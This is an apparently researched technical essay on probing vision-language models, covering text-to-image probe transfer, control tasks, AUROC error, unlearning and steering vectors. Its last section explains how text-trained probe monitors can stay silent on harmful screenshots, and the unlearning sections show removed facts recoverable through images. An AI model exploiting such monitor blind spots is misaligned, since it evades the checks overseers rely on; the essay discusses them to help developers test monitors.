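Researchers should check the photographs at the encoder's input resolution to make sure the dogs are still visible. Labels can also describe something that no picture contains. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) probed Qwen2.5-VL for the concreteness and imagery of words (imagery is how easily a word brings a picture to mind). Probes on the image tokens did poorly at every layer. But concreteness and imagery are properties of words that a photograph need not reveal, so this failure is weak evidence about what the model retains from images.

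Recentring can repair a misplaced threshold, but it can't change a single probe's AUROC.

To align the modalities, the researcher collects captioned photographs in which neither the picture nor the caption includes a dog. The next step is to fit a matrix M and a vector c so that, for each photograph's activation h, Mh + c lies close to the activation of its caption. The frozen text probe then scores new photographs, with and without dogs, as

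w·(Mh + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·h + (w·c + b)

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on h, with weights Mᵀw. M and c are the same for every photograph, so they can't add information about any particular one, and a high AUROC on new photographs proves that h already contained the concept. A native linear probe with enough training data would find it too. Alignment also shows that the dog direction changed between text and images in the same way as directions for other things.

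That conclusion depends on leaving dogs out of the pairs. If some captions mentioned dogs, those captions would act as labels, and M could learn to detect dogs just as a native probe does. A failed alignment proves little, because the pairs may leave the direction of the missing concept largely undetermined, as with the rotations that Xing and colleagues fitted to five emotions.

### Native probes and random labels

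A native probe trained on 200 photographs in 4,096 dimensions can almost always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Perfect training accuracy is therefore not evidence that the information survives, and only held-out photographs can test the probe.

Held-out photographs are a poor test if they resemble the training photographs too closely. If a dataset has ten pictures of each dog, split between the training and test sets, a probe can recognise individual dogs in the test set without having learned anything general about dogs.

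Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this kind of memorisation. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. As a control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared. A probe could do well on these control labels only by memorising words. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels.

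| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real labels and 21.6 points higher on random ones. Its small advantage on real labels could therefore come from a greater capacity to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of that capacity with almost no loss of accuracy on real labels. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not reliably help.

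As a control for the dog probe, the researcher can assign each animal or location a random label, use that label for all its photographs, and split the photographs as in the real test. A high control score means the probe can recognise individual animals or places across the split. Keeping all photographs of one animal on the same side of the split prevents this, because the probe can't predict the random label of an animal it wasn't trained on.

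A probe can also infer an example's label from its source. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed in a patching experiment, where researchers insert an activation from one run of a model into another run. Activations from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gave all activations at the same position one random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this second control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. If the dog photographs came mostly from one website and the others from another, the equivalent control would be to shuffle labels within each website.

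Control scores can be hard to interpret. The probing method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% when each word was assigned a random part of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap is Hewitt and Liang's measure of selectivity, and it was the smallest of any method compared, though another of the paper's tests had found the same method the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't encode random labels. An activation that identifies a word also determines that word's random label, so a high control score may reflect the activations as much as the probe.

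### How many photographs the tests need

If a probe's scores carry no information, its AUROC on n₁ photographs with dogs and n₀ without has a standard error of

√[ (n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀) ]

With 100 images that contain the concept and 100 that don't, the standard error of a chance-level AUROC is about 0.04. Chance results then fall between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time, so an AUROC of 0.55 is no evidence that the probe has found anything. With 1,000 of each, the standard error is 0.013, and 0.55 would be nearly four standard errors above chance, which suggests a weak but real signal.

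Testing many layers makes a high score by luck more likely. If 32 layers all perform at chance and their scores are independent, the best AUROC with 100 photographs per class will average about 0.58. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces the effect, but the researcher should still choose the layer using one set of photographs and report its score on another.

If the native score keeps rising as the researcher adds photographs to the training set, a failure with the original, smaller set may only reflect a shortage of data.

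### Nonlinear probes, other tokens and earlier layers

A nonlinear probe needs the same held-out photographs and control labels as a linear one, and Hewitt and Liang's results support using a small network. If the nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear probe failed, the concept is present but not linearly readable. If it fails too, another type of nonlinear probe may still succeed, as happened with the gendered word vectors.

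The concept may also be at token positions that the probe did not cover. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a study of how vision-language models process diagrams, trained separate linear probes on the vision encoder, the language model's image tokens and its text tokens, and tracked accuracy by layer and position. Averaging activations across all tokens is a poor substitute for separate probes because it can hide differences between them. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, probes on text tokens scored higher than probes on image tokens, and probes on the average of text and image activations scored in between.

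Comparing a layer with an earlier one is fair only if the researcher knows everywhere image information enters the model. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* points out that in Qwen3-VL, four projectors insert features from different depths of the vision encoder into selected layers of the language model. A concept missing from one layer can therefore enter at a later one.

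A concept may also disappear in the projector. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) examines this step without labels by comparing an image patch's five nearest neighbours at the start of the vision encoder with its five nearest after the projector. A change in neighbours shows that the vectors were rearranged, but not that the projector lost anything, because even an invertible map can change which vectors are close together.

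### Why one success outweighs many failures

If even one probe recovers a concept from a model's activations on held-out photographs, those activations contain the concept. When a probe fails, a different one might still succeed, though repeated failures make it less likely that the concept is present in a simple form.

A native probe can succeed without detecting the intended concept. If most of the dog photographs show grass and most of the others show kitchens, the probe may detect grass. The activations then contain something that predicts the label, but not necessarily information about dogs. Using photographs of the same places with and without a dog would remove this doubt.

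Retraining differs from the other tests because it changes the model. If a late layer encodes dogs after retraining, its original activations may still have contained no information about dogs. Retraining may have changed the later layers so that they pass on information the encoder already supplied.

### Two invented cases and a variant

The AUROCs below are invented. Each comes from 100 held-out photographs with a dog and 100 without.

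| Probe | Hidden | Destroyed | Never encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text probe on text | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Text probe on images | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Native linear probe, late layers | 0.93 | about 0.55 | about 0.55 |
| Native nonlinear probe, late layers | not needed | about 0.55 | about 0.55 |
| Native probe, vision encoder | not needed | 0.90 | about 0.55 |

In the **hidden** case, the native score is 0.93 with a standard error of about 0.02, so chance can't explain it. The late activations linearly encode the concept, or something that closely accompanies it, but the text probe fails to detect it. Under the Gaussian model, the text probe keeps only about 9% of the native separation, as if the direction had turned by 85°. The text probe might also have learned a cue found only in text.

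These results suggest that the concept was destroyed. The encoder probe's score of 0.90 shows that the photographs and labels are good enough and that the training procedure works. The language model gets its information about the photograph from the encoder, so the concept was available earlier, but none of the late-layer probes recovered it. Before concluding that it was destroyed, the researcher should make the comparison fair. Late activations may have several times as many dimensions as the encoder's, in which case a late probe needs more training photographs to do equally well. Probing the projector's output and then each layer in turn would show where the score drops.

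The researcher should also ask the model whether each photograph shows a dog. The final activations determine the answer, so if the answers are much better than chance, those activations contain the concept and the late probes failed to detect it. If the answers are poor too, the concept counts as destroyed with respect to all the readout methods tried.

**Never encoded.** If the probes on the encoder also fail, the model most likely never encoded the dogs. This is the least certain of the three conclusions, because no probe has succeeded on these photographs, and bad labels or a faulty training procedure would give the same results. If the same procedure succeeds on another object in the photographs, such as cars, the researcher knows that the procedure works. Another easy check is to crop the photographs so that the dog fills the frame. If the probes then succeed, the dogs were probably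 too small for the encoder.

### Attributes that image encoders carry

What image encoders usually represent affects how plausible it is that a model never encoded a concept. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) tested what they represent using semantic norms, which are attributes people name when asked to describe a thing, such as "has a beak" or "tastes good". GPT-4o judged which of 278 attributes applied to each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each image encoder, the researchers averaged the embeddings of each object's photographs, trained a linear probe for each attribute, and tested it on objects not used in training. Scores are in F1 points, minus the score expected from guessing by frequency.

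| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, random weights | none | 15.4 |
| ViT-MAE | images only | 35.6 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 44.5 |
| Swin-V2 | images only | 47.0 |
| Encoder of Qwen2.5-VL | images and text | 46.8 |
| CLIP, image encoder | images and text | 48.4 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 50.1 |
| GloVe word vectors | text only | 39.1 |
| Gemma | text only | 49.8 |

The easiest attributes to predict concerned category, movement and taste. "Is a mammal" was the best-predicted attribute across models, and "different sizes" was the worst. The stronger image encoders outperformed static word vectors such as GloVe even on attributes that describe an object's function or encyclopaedic facts about it. An encoder may therefore represent an attribute that a photograph doesn't show directly.

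Some of these probes probably detected something other than the attribute they were meant to predict. Everything that "tastes good" is food, so a probe can score well on taste by recognising food. Oneata and colleagues found that attributes were easier to predict when their examples fell mostly within one broad category, with a correlation of 0.594 for CLIP's image encoder. The random network's score of 15.4 shows that even untrained image features can predict some attributes.

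The study also used averages over many photographs, so an attribute that its probes could read may be unreadable in a single picture. It had too few positive examples to train nonlinear probes, so an attribute that scored badly may still be present in a nonlinear form.

### Old probes after new training

The same reasoning applies whenever a network's activations change after a probe is trained on them. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (*Lost or Hidden?*, 2026) studied continual learning, in which a network learns one set of classes and then others, and often gets worse at the first set. They trained a small image classifier, ResNet18, on several such sequences. The probes they fitted after the first stage correspond to the text probe, and the activations after later training correspond to the activations from photographs.

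They compared ordinary training with three methods meant to limit forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) discourages changes to important weights, Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the network to preserve its old outputs, and DER++ replays stored examples. The table gives the classifier's own accuracy on the first five classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, before and after it learned the other five.

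| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.3% | 66.9% |
| EWC | 72.3% | 46.1% |
| DER++ | 93.4% | 85.6% |
| LwF | 91.4% | 90.8% |

To find out whether the lost classes were still readable, Filus and colleagues ran the same images through the old and new versions of the network and fitted a linear translation from new activations to old ones. It minimised

average of |W h_new + b − h_old|²

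over the training images for the original classes. They then translated the activations of held-out images and applied the old probes. This restored most of the lost accuracy under every method, though only LwF recovered fully. As in the alignment test, a translation followed by an old probe is equivalent to one linear probe on the new activations, so the recovered accuracy proves that the information was there.

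These pairs are better than pairs of captions and photographs because both versions of the network process the same image. But they include the classes under test, so the result shows that a linear reader exists, but not that the researcher could have found it from unrelated images.

In a longer sequence of ten sets of classes, recovery stayed nearly constant with LwF but declined somewhat with ordinary training and DER++ as the network learned more. A three-layer nonlinear translator did no better than the linear one and usually did slightly worse. Filus and colleagues attribute the unrecovered accuracy to a partial loss of information and to remaining difficulty in reading it.

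In this experiment, the gap that remains after translation doesn't measure how much information the network lost, because the translation may also have missed some. The translation is fitted to reproduce all the old activations, so it may neglect directions with little variance even if the old probe depended on them. A new probe trained directly on the class labels might recover more.

Filus and colleagues also looked for individual concepts, using sparse autoencoders trained on the old activations. Some features responded to recognisable things, such as penguins or brown furry objects. After further training, many features were no longer active, but translation often made them active again. For the rest, the researchers trained linear classifiers to predict the feature from the new activations. They called a concept lost only if the classifier's F1 score was exactly zero, and found none.

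That criterion is almost impossible to meet, because a single correct detection gives an F1 above zero. If a feature is active in 5% of images, a classifier that flags half of all images at random would have an F1 of about 0.09, and the feature would count as decodable. The researchers acknowledge that very low scores may mean only marginal recovery.

Balanced accuracy, for which 0.5 is chance, is more informative than F1. After ordinary training, one feature had an F1 of only 0.28 but a balanced accuracy of 0.75, so the new activations did contain information about it. On average, features remained easier to predict under LwF and EWC than under ordinary training and DER++. The old classifier's performance was a poor guide to how much of the old detail remained, since its accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 classes had fallen to 46.1% under EWC but was still 85.6% under DER++.

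### Removing knowledge through one modality

Machine unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, for example to protect someone's privacy. Researchers usually judge whether it worked by the model's answers. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to forget facts about 250 people, places and other entities. They used either text that named the entity or text with a picture in place of the name, then asked about the same facts in both forms.

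In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most effective unlearning method had these results when it updated all the model's weights:

| Unlearning used | Accuracy on text questions | Accuracy on image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Text | 49.8% | 71.0% |
| Images with text | 62.9% | 45.2% |

Unlearning through text reduced accuracy on text questions by about two fifths, but on image questions by only about one seventh. Averaged over four methods and two ways of updating the weights, the proportional reduction was 21.2 percentage points smaller when unlearning carried over from text to images, and 12.2 points smaller from images to text. After one form of text unlearning, the model, when asked about Taylor Swift by name, said it did not know where she was born, but it correctly answered "West Reading" when shown her picture.

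A correct answer of this kind shows that the fact is still stored in the model. A developer who tested only text questions would have greatly overestimated how well the unlearning worked.

### A lost association or a lost concept

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, made a related comparison with 139 real concepts, including people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. They made models unlearn some of these concepts, then tested the models on new images of them. They interpret failure on images but not on text questions as loss of the association between the concept's appearance and the model's knowledge of it, and failure on both as loss of the concept itself. The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the unlearned concepts.

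| Unlearning method | Image questions | Text questions | Their classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.82% | 86.32% | |
| RMU | 2.48% | 83.91% | association lost |
| SCRUB | 3.07% | 41.22% | association lost |
| GADiff | 13.91% | 31.10% | concept lost |
| MANU | 49.65% | 35.62% | concept lost |

RMU, which pushes activations for the unwanted concepts towards a random vector, is the clearest case of removing only an association. In this experiment it nearly eliminated correct answers about images but hardly affected those about text. The text score of 83.91% shows that the model kept its knowledge of the named concepts. SCRUB is harder to classify because it halved accuracy on text questions, though it still counts as having removed only an association.

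The score of 2.48% doesn't establish Chew and colleagues' conclusion that the model no longer recognises the concept in images after RMU. Guessing would score higher on any question with fewer than about 40 options, so the model must have avoided the correct option or failed to give a valid answer. Either could happen even if the concept could still be decoded from the image activations. Native probes on the vision encoder, and on layers before the one that RMU altered, could test whether it can.

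Failure on both kinds of question is equally inconclusive. GADiff, for example, also reduced accuracy from 86.69% to 56.70% on image questions about concepts the model was supposed to keep, so some of the wrong answers about unlearned concepts may reflect general damage to the model.

### Restoring a concept by brief retraining

If a model regains a concept after training on only a few examples, it may have kept most of what it needs to represent the concept. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that brief retraining on a few images restored between 0% and about 92% of an image generator's lost ability to draw parachutes, depending on the removal method. The paper interprets fast recovery as a sign that the knowledge was hidden, and slow recovery as a sign that something else had replaced it.

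Fast recovery is hard to interpret without a comparison, because a capable model may learn a new object from a few images. For the dog probe, the researcher could give the same retraining to a similar model that had never encoded dogs. If both models learned equally quickly, the speed would not be evidence that the knowledge had survived.

Another check is to retrain the model on a few dog breeds and test it on very different ones. A model that kept its concept of dogs should improve on the other breeds too, while one learning from scratch would probably improve mainly on breeds like those it was retrained on. Slow recovery is also ambiguous, since the retraining may have used too few images or adjusted the wrong layers.

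## Information that a probe can read and the model does not use

A native probe shows what information a researcher can recover from a model's activations. The model's later layers may not use that information when they turn the activations into an answer, so the model may still answer as though the information were missing.

Like a text probe, the later layers of a vision-language model built on a language model learned most of what they do from text but receive activations from images. An offset, rotation or compression in those activations can therefore cause errors in both. But the layers and the probe may fail on different images, because the layers are nonlinear, they can use every token position, and in many models developers have fine-tuned them on images.

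### Traffic scenes that differ in one detail

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* compares what linear probes can read from a model with the model's own answers. The researchers used a driving simulator to make sets of images that were identical except for one detail, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which of a truck's blinkers was on. They placed the object 5 to 50 metres from the camera. They tested five small vision-language models, one of them in two versions. For each concept and distance, they trained linear probes on the projector's output and on every layer of the vision encoder and language model, then tested the probes on images from a different simulated town. They also asked each model about the concept and took its most probable next token as the answer.

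Either reader can succeed where the other fails, as these results for objects at 5 metres show. Chance is 50% throughout.

| | Model answers well | Model answers at about chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe succeeds** | Blinker, Ovis2.5: probe on last token 100%, model 100% | Blinker, InternVL3.5: probe on last token 99.9%, model 50% |
| **Probe does poorly** | Blinker, Ovis2.5: probe on encoder average 57.7%, model 100% | Pedestrian's direction, Qwen3-VL: probe on last token 60.5%, model 45% |

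In the lower left case, the probe failed because it received an average over all image patches, which discards their positions. When the researchers averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, probes on Ovis2.5's encoder reached about 92%. The model had access to every patch, so the averaging did not affect it.

The researchers call it a perceptual failure when the concept is not linearly encoded at the model's last layer, and a cognitive failure when it is encoded there but the model answers wrongly. The next table gives the range of accuracies across the six models at the shortest distance, which was 10 metres for the side of the road and 5 metres for everything else.

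| Concept | Chance | Probe, encoder average | Probe, last token at last layer | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 50% | 93–100% | 95–100% | 87–100% |
| Barrel present | 50% | 94–99% | 100% | 82–100% |
| Number of pedestrians | 20% | 61–74% | 82–89% | 76–87% |
| Number of barrels | 20% | 74–95% | 96–98% | 74–91% |
| Which blinker is on | 50% | 53–58% | 89–100% | 50–100% |
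| Side of road | 50% | 63–74% | 98–100% | 63–100% |
| Pedestrian's direction | 50% | 56–71% | 61–67% | 45–53% |
| Bicycle's direction | 50% | 70–86% | 75–87% | 38–50% |

The clearest cognitive failure is on the bicycle's direction, where no model answered better than chance but every probe did much better. On questions about blinkers, Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL answered perfectly, while InternVL3.5 and DriveFusionQA, a model fine-tuned for driving, scored 50%. The remaining model, VST, scored 58% with supervised fine-tuning alone and 81% with reinforcement learning added. The probe scored 98% or more on both versions, so the extra training mainly improved the model's use of information it already had.

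Probe accuracy depended heavily on distance. From the middle layers of the encoder onwards, probes for the presence of an object were close to perfect at 5 to 20 metres but did worse at 30 to 50 metres. For blinkers at short range, accuracy jumped from about 55% to 95% within one or two middle layers of the language model, where the question could guide the processing. At 20 metres or more, the language model could not recover which blinker was on. Probes for the bicycle's direction fell almost to chance at these distances, even when they received separate averages for the left and right of the image.

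The researchers trained no nonlinear probes, and they acknowledge that "not linearly encoded" is a much weaker claim than "absent". Averaging also weakens the signal from distant objects, since the box around a traffic barrel at 30 metres covers only 0.07% of the image. Probes on the language model also received the last token, and they did better at long range, though still worse than at short range. Some of the apparent failure of perception may therefore be a limit of the probe.

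### The output layer as a fixed linear probe

At the last layer, the model's choice between two answers is itself a linear classification. A language model scores each token in its vocabulary as u·h, where h is the final activation at the last position and u is a fixed vector for that token. Its preference for "left" over "right" is

(u_left − u_right)·h

A probe's weights and threshold are trained on h, but the model has to read the same h with fixed weights and a fixed threshold. If the probe is right 99.9% of the time and the model 50%, the model's fixed direction may miss the difference between the two classes, or it may rank the images correctly but have the threshold in the wrong place. A bad threshold is plausible for InternVL3.5 and DriveFusionQA, because a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50% on a balanced test. The AUROC of the model's own preference would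 distinguish these two explanations, but the researchers report only accuracy.

Other tokens can also compete with the right answer. A classifier trained on the models' output scores, and limited to a few tokens, often closed most of the gap between model and probe. Many of the tokens it used were variants of the answers, such as different forms of "none". In other cases, no small set of tokens helped.

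The researchers also added the probes' weights to the activations while the models described an image. In InternVL3.5, this changed which blinker the description mentioned in 26 of 31 usable cases, although the model had answered the blinker question at chance. In DriveFusionQA, it changed the number of pedestrians in only 3 of 38, although a probe could read that number with 82% accuracy. The researchers added the weights at five strengths and counted a case as a success if any of them worked, so the experiment shows that a probe's direction can influence the output, not that it normally does.

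### A decoder trained on text

*Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (Billa, 2026) offers a general explanation for why a model fails to use information that a probe can read. In communication theory, a mismatched decoder is a receiver built for one source that has to interpret signals from another. Billa argues that a language model trained on text is such a decoder when it receives speech or images, and can extract only the information that lies along directions in which text representations also vary.

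The theory measures what a fixed decoder can extract by its generalised mutual information,

GMI = E[ ℓ(Z, Y) − log E e^ℓ(Z′, Y) ]

where ℓ(Z, Y) is the log-probability that the model gives the correct next token Y after receiving activation Z, and Z′ is another activation drawn at random. The GMI is high if the real activation makes the correct token much more probable than a random one does. Billa defines the accessibility gap for a concept as its mutual information with the activations minus the GMI. This resembles usable information for a family with a single reader.

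Billa's formula is flawed because it draws Z′ only from activations that go with the same correct token, so by Jensen's inequality the result can never be above zero. The standard definition draws Z′ without regard to Y. Billa also derives a limit on how much the GMI can change between text and another modality. The limit depends on the model's sensitivity to its input multiplied by the distance between the two distributions of activations, and Billa claims that this product ranks models by how much they lose. The measurements don't support this claim. Qwen2-Audio, with a product of 19, lost 39% of its probe accuracy for speaker identity between the projector and the last layer, while one of the image models had a product of 54 and lost nothing.

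The experiments are more persuasive than the theory, especially for speech. Billa trained native probes on two speech models and three vision-language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of the speech models, Ultravox, attaches a speech encoder to Llama-3.1-8B. A probe on its last layer identified the speaker's emotion, out of six, with 55.7% accuracy. The model was right only 17.3% of the time, about chance, and usually answered "neutral". Billa then fine-tuned only the language model on questions about emotion. The model's accuracy rose to 61.8%, while the probe's rose only to 63.2%. Most of the information had therefore already reached the last layer, and fine-tuning taught the model to use it.

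Billa also removed directions from the projector's output. A direction counted as modality-specific if text varied less than half as much along it as speech or images did. The table gives the change in the model's loss when predicting text, where a negative number is an improvement. Billa removed about the same number of directions in each comparison.

| Model | Variance in modality-specific directions | Loss after removing them | After removing text-aligned directions | After removing random directions |
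|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox (speech) | 63.6% | −1.4% | −0.3% | +0.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio (speech) | 97.6% | −0.1% | +1.0% | +0.2% |
| Prismatic with DINOv2 (images) | 71.0% | −11.1% | −0.07% | −5.1% |
| Prismatic with SigLIP (images) | 24.6% | −0.5% | −0.7% | −0.2% |

In Ultravox, removing 64% of the variance slightly improved the loss, which suggests that the model was treating that variance as noise. But the share of variance removed does not measure how much information was removed, and the loss covers only the text the model had to predict. A direction that carries the speaker's identity may not help predict that text, yet the model may need it to answer a question about who is speaking.

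For images, the results depend on the encoder, which is the only difference between the two Prismatic models. Removing modality-specific directions improved the model with DINOv2, which learned from images alone, by 11.1%. Removing random directions also helped, but about half of them were probably modality-specific, so this is roughly what Billa's account predicts. With SigLIP, which learned from images and captions, all the effects were below 1%, and removing text-aligned directions helped more than removing modality-specific ones.

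Probes could still read object categories at the last layer with both image models. Accuracy across 69 categories stayed at 79.2% from the projector to the last layer with DINOv2 and rose from 80.4% to 81.9% with SigLIP. Billa calls the collapse in vision partial. These probes were all native, so the study doesn't measure how well a text probe would work on images.

### Text-derived vectors that change answers about images

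Other experiments show that vision-language models can use what they learned from text when processing pictures. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, gave models five written examples of a task, such as "Persimmon: orange" for naming a food's colour. They copied the activation, called a task vector, at the last separator between question and answer. They then inserted it at the same layer and position while the model processed a picture with no instructions.

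With the task vector, Idefics2 gave the right answer 51% of the time, averaged over six tasks, compared with 1% without it. Putting the same written examples in the prompt gave only 18%. The prompt contained everything the model needed, so this is another case of a model not using information it has. Task vectors from Mistral, the text-only model from which Idefics2 was built, worked just as well (52%).

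A task vector specifies what to do, but the model still has to get the food's identity from the picture, so the result doesn't show that pictures and words encode a persimmon along the same direction. Luo and colleagues found that task vectors clustered by task, while the activations for the pictures and words themselves remained separate at the same layer. A text probe might transfer well at the position that holds the task and badly at the image tokens.

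Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took a direction for "red" from the text-only model Gemma 2. They added it to the image tokens of a yellow-orange picture in PaliGemma 2, which was built from Gemma 2. As they increased the strength, the model's most probable colour changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. The intermediate orange suggests that the model combined the added red with the colour in the picture. Xing and colleagues similarly found that emotion vectors from stories changed how models interpreted faces.

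Gan and colleagues also used text vectors to improve answers. For spatial relations, they took the average activation for words that express such relations and subtracted the average for other words. They chose the layer and strength on several hundred questions and tested on 150 others. In the smallest PaliGemma 2 model, adding the vector at the text tokens raised accuracy from 76.0% to 83.3%, but adding it at the image tokens raised it only to 78.7%. Those gains amount to 11 and 4 questions, so the evidence about image tokens is weak. Some gains on other datasets were much larger, such as on CLEVR, a set of rendered shapes, where a vector for counting raised Idefics3's accuracy from 59.8% to 94.0%.

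These vectors represent counting or spatial relations in general, not the number three or the position "left". They may work much like task vectors, by making the model attend to the right kind of detail. The improvement shows that the picture supplied information the model wasn't using, but it doesn't show that this information lay along the text direction.

### Recognising a picture without recalling the facts

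A model may also use a concept for one purpose and not for another. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, tested seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families on facts about landmarks, foods and everyday things. They kept a question only if the model could identify the thing in the picture and answer correctly when given both the picture and the thing's name. They also dropped questions that the model could answer when shown an uninformative picture, such as random pixels.

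The models answered 84.70% of questions correctly when the text named what the picture showed, and 42.05% when they had only the picture. The questions had been selected using a test that included the name, which favours the named version. But selection can't explain the whole gap, because on simple sums, which the models almost always got right in text, accuracy fell from 98.66% to 31.28% when one of the numbers appeared as a handwritten digit. The models could recognise the digit, so their activations contained its identity in a form they could use to name it but often not to add it.

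In one LLaVA model, Ashok and colleagues found that the probability of the final answer began to rise at earlier layers when recall succeeded than when it failed. Linear probes on the last token could detect the failures with over 92% accuracy. The model therefore gave wrong answers even when its activations showed that they were likely to be wrong.

These models are several years old, and the gap may have narrowed since. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' unlearning study, the original Qwen3-VL-8B answered questions almost as well from pictures as from names. That study used different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

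### When a text-trained monitor stays silent

A safety monitor that uses a probe trained on harmful text may raise no alarm when a user uploads a harmful screenshot. The model may not have registered the harmful content, or it may be acting on it through directions the probe can't read. In Guo and colleagues' refusal experiments, later layers encoded a difference between harmful and benign inputs that the text direction did not capture. An alarm is equally poor evidence about behaviour, since a model can encode a detail as clearly as InternVL3.5 encoded the blinkers and still answer no better than chance.

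A developer can test for the dangerous case with pairs of images that differ only in the harmful detail. If the model's reply changes with the detail and the monitor's score doesn't, the model is using information that the monitor can't read. If neither changes, the detail may still be present in the activations. Further training could teach the model to use it, as happened with emotion in Ultravox, and the monitor might still not detect it.
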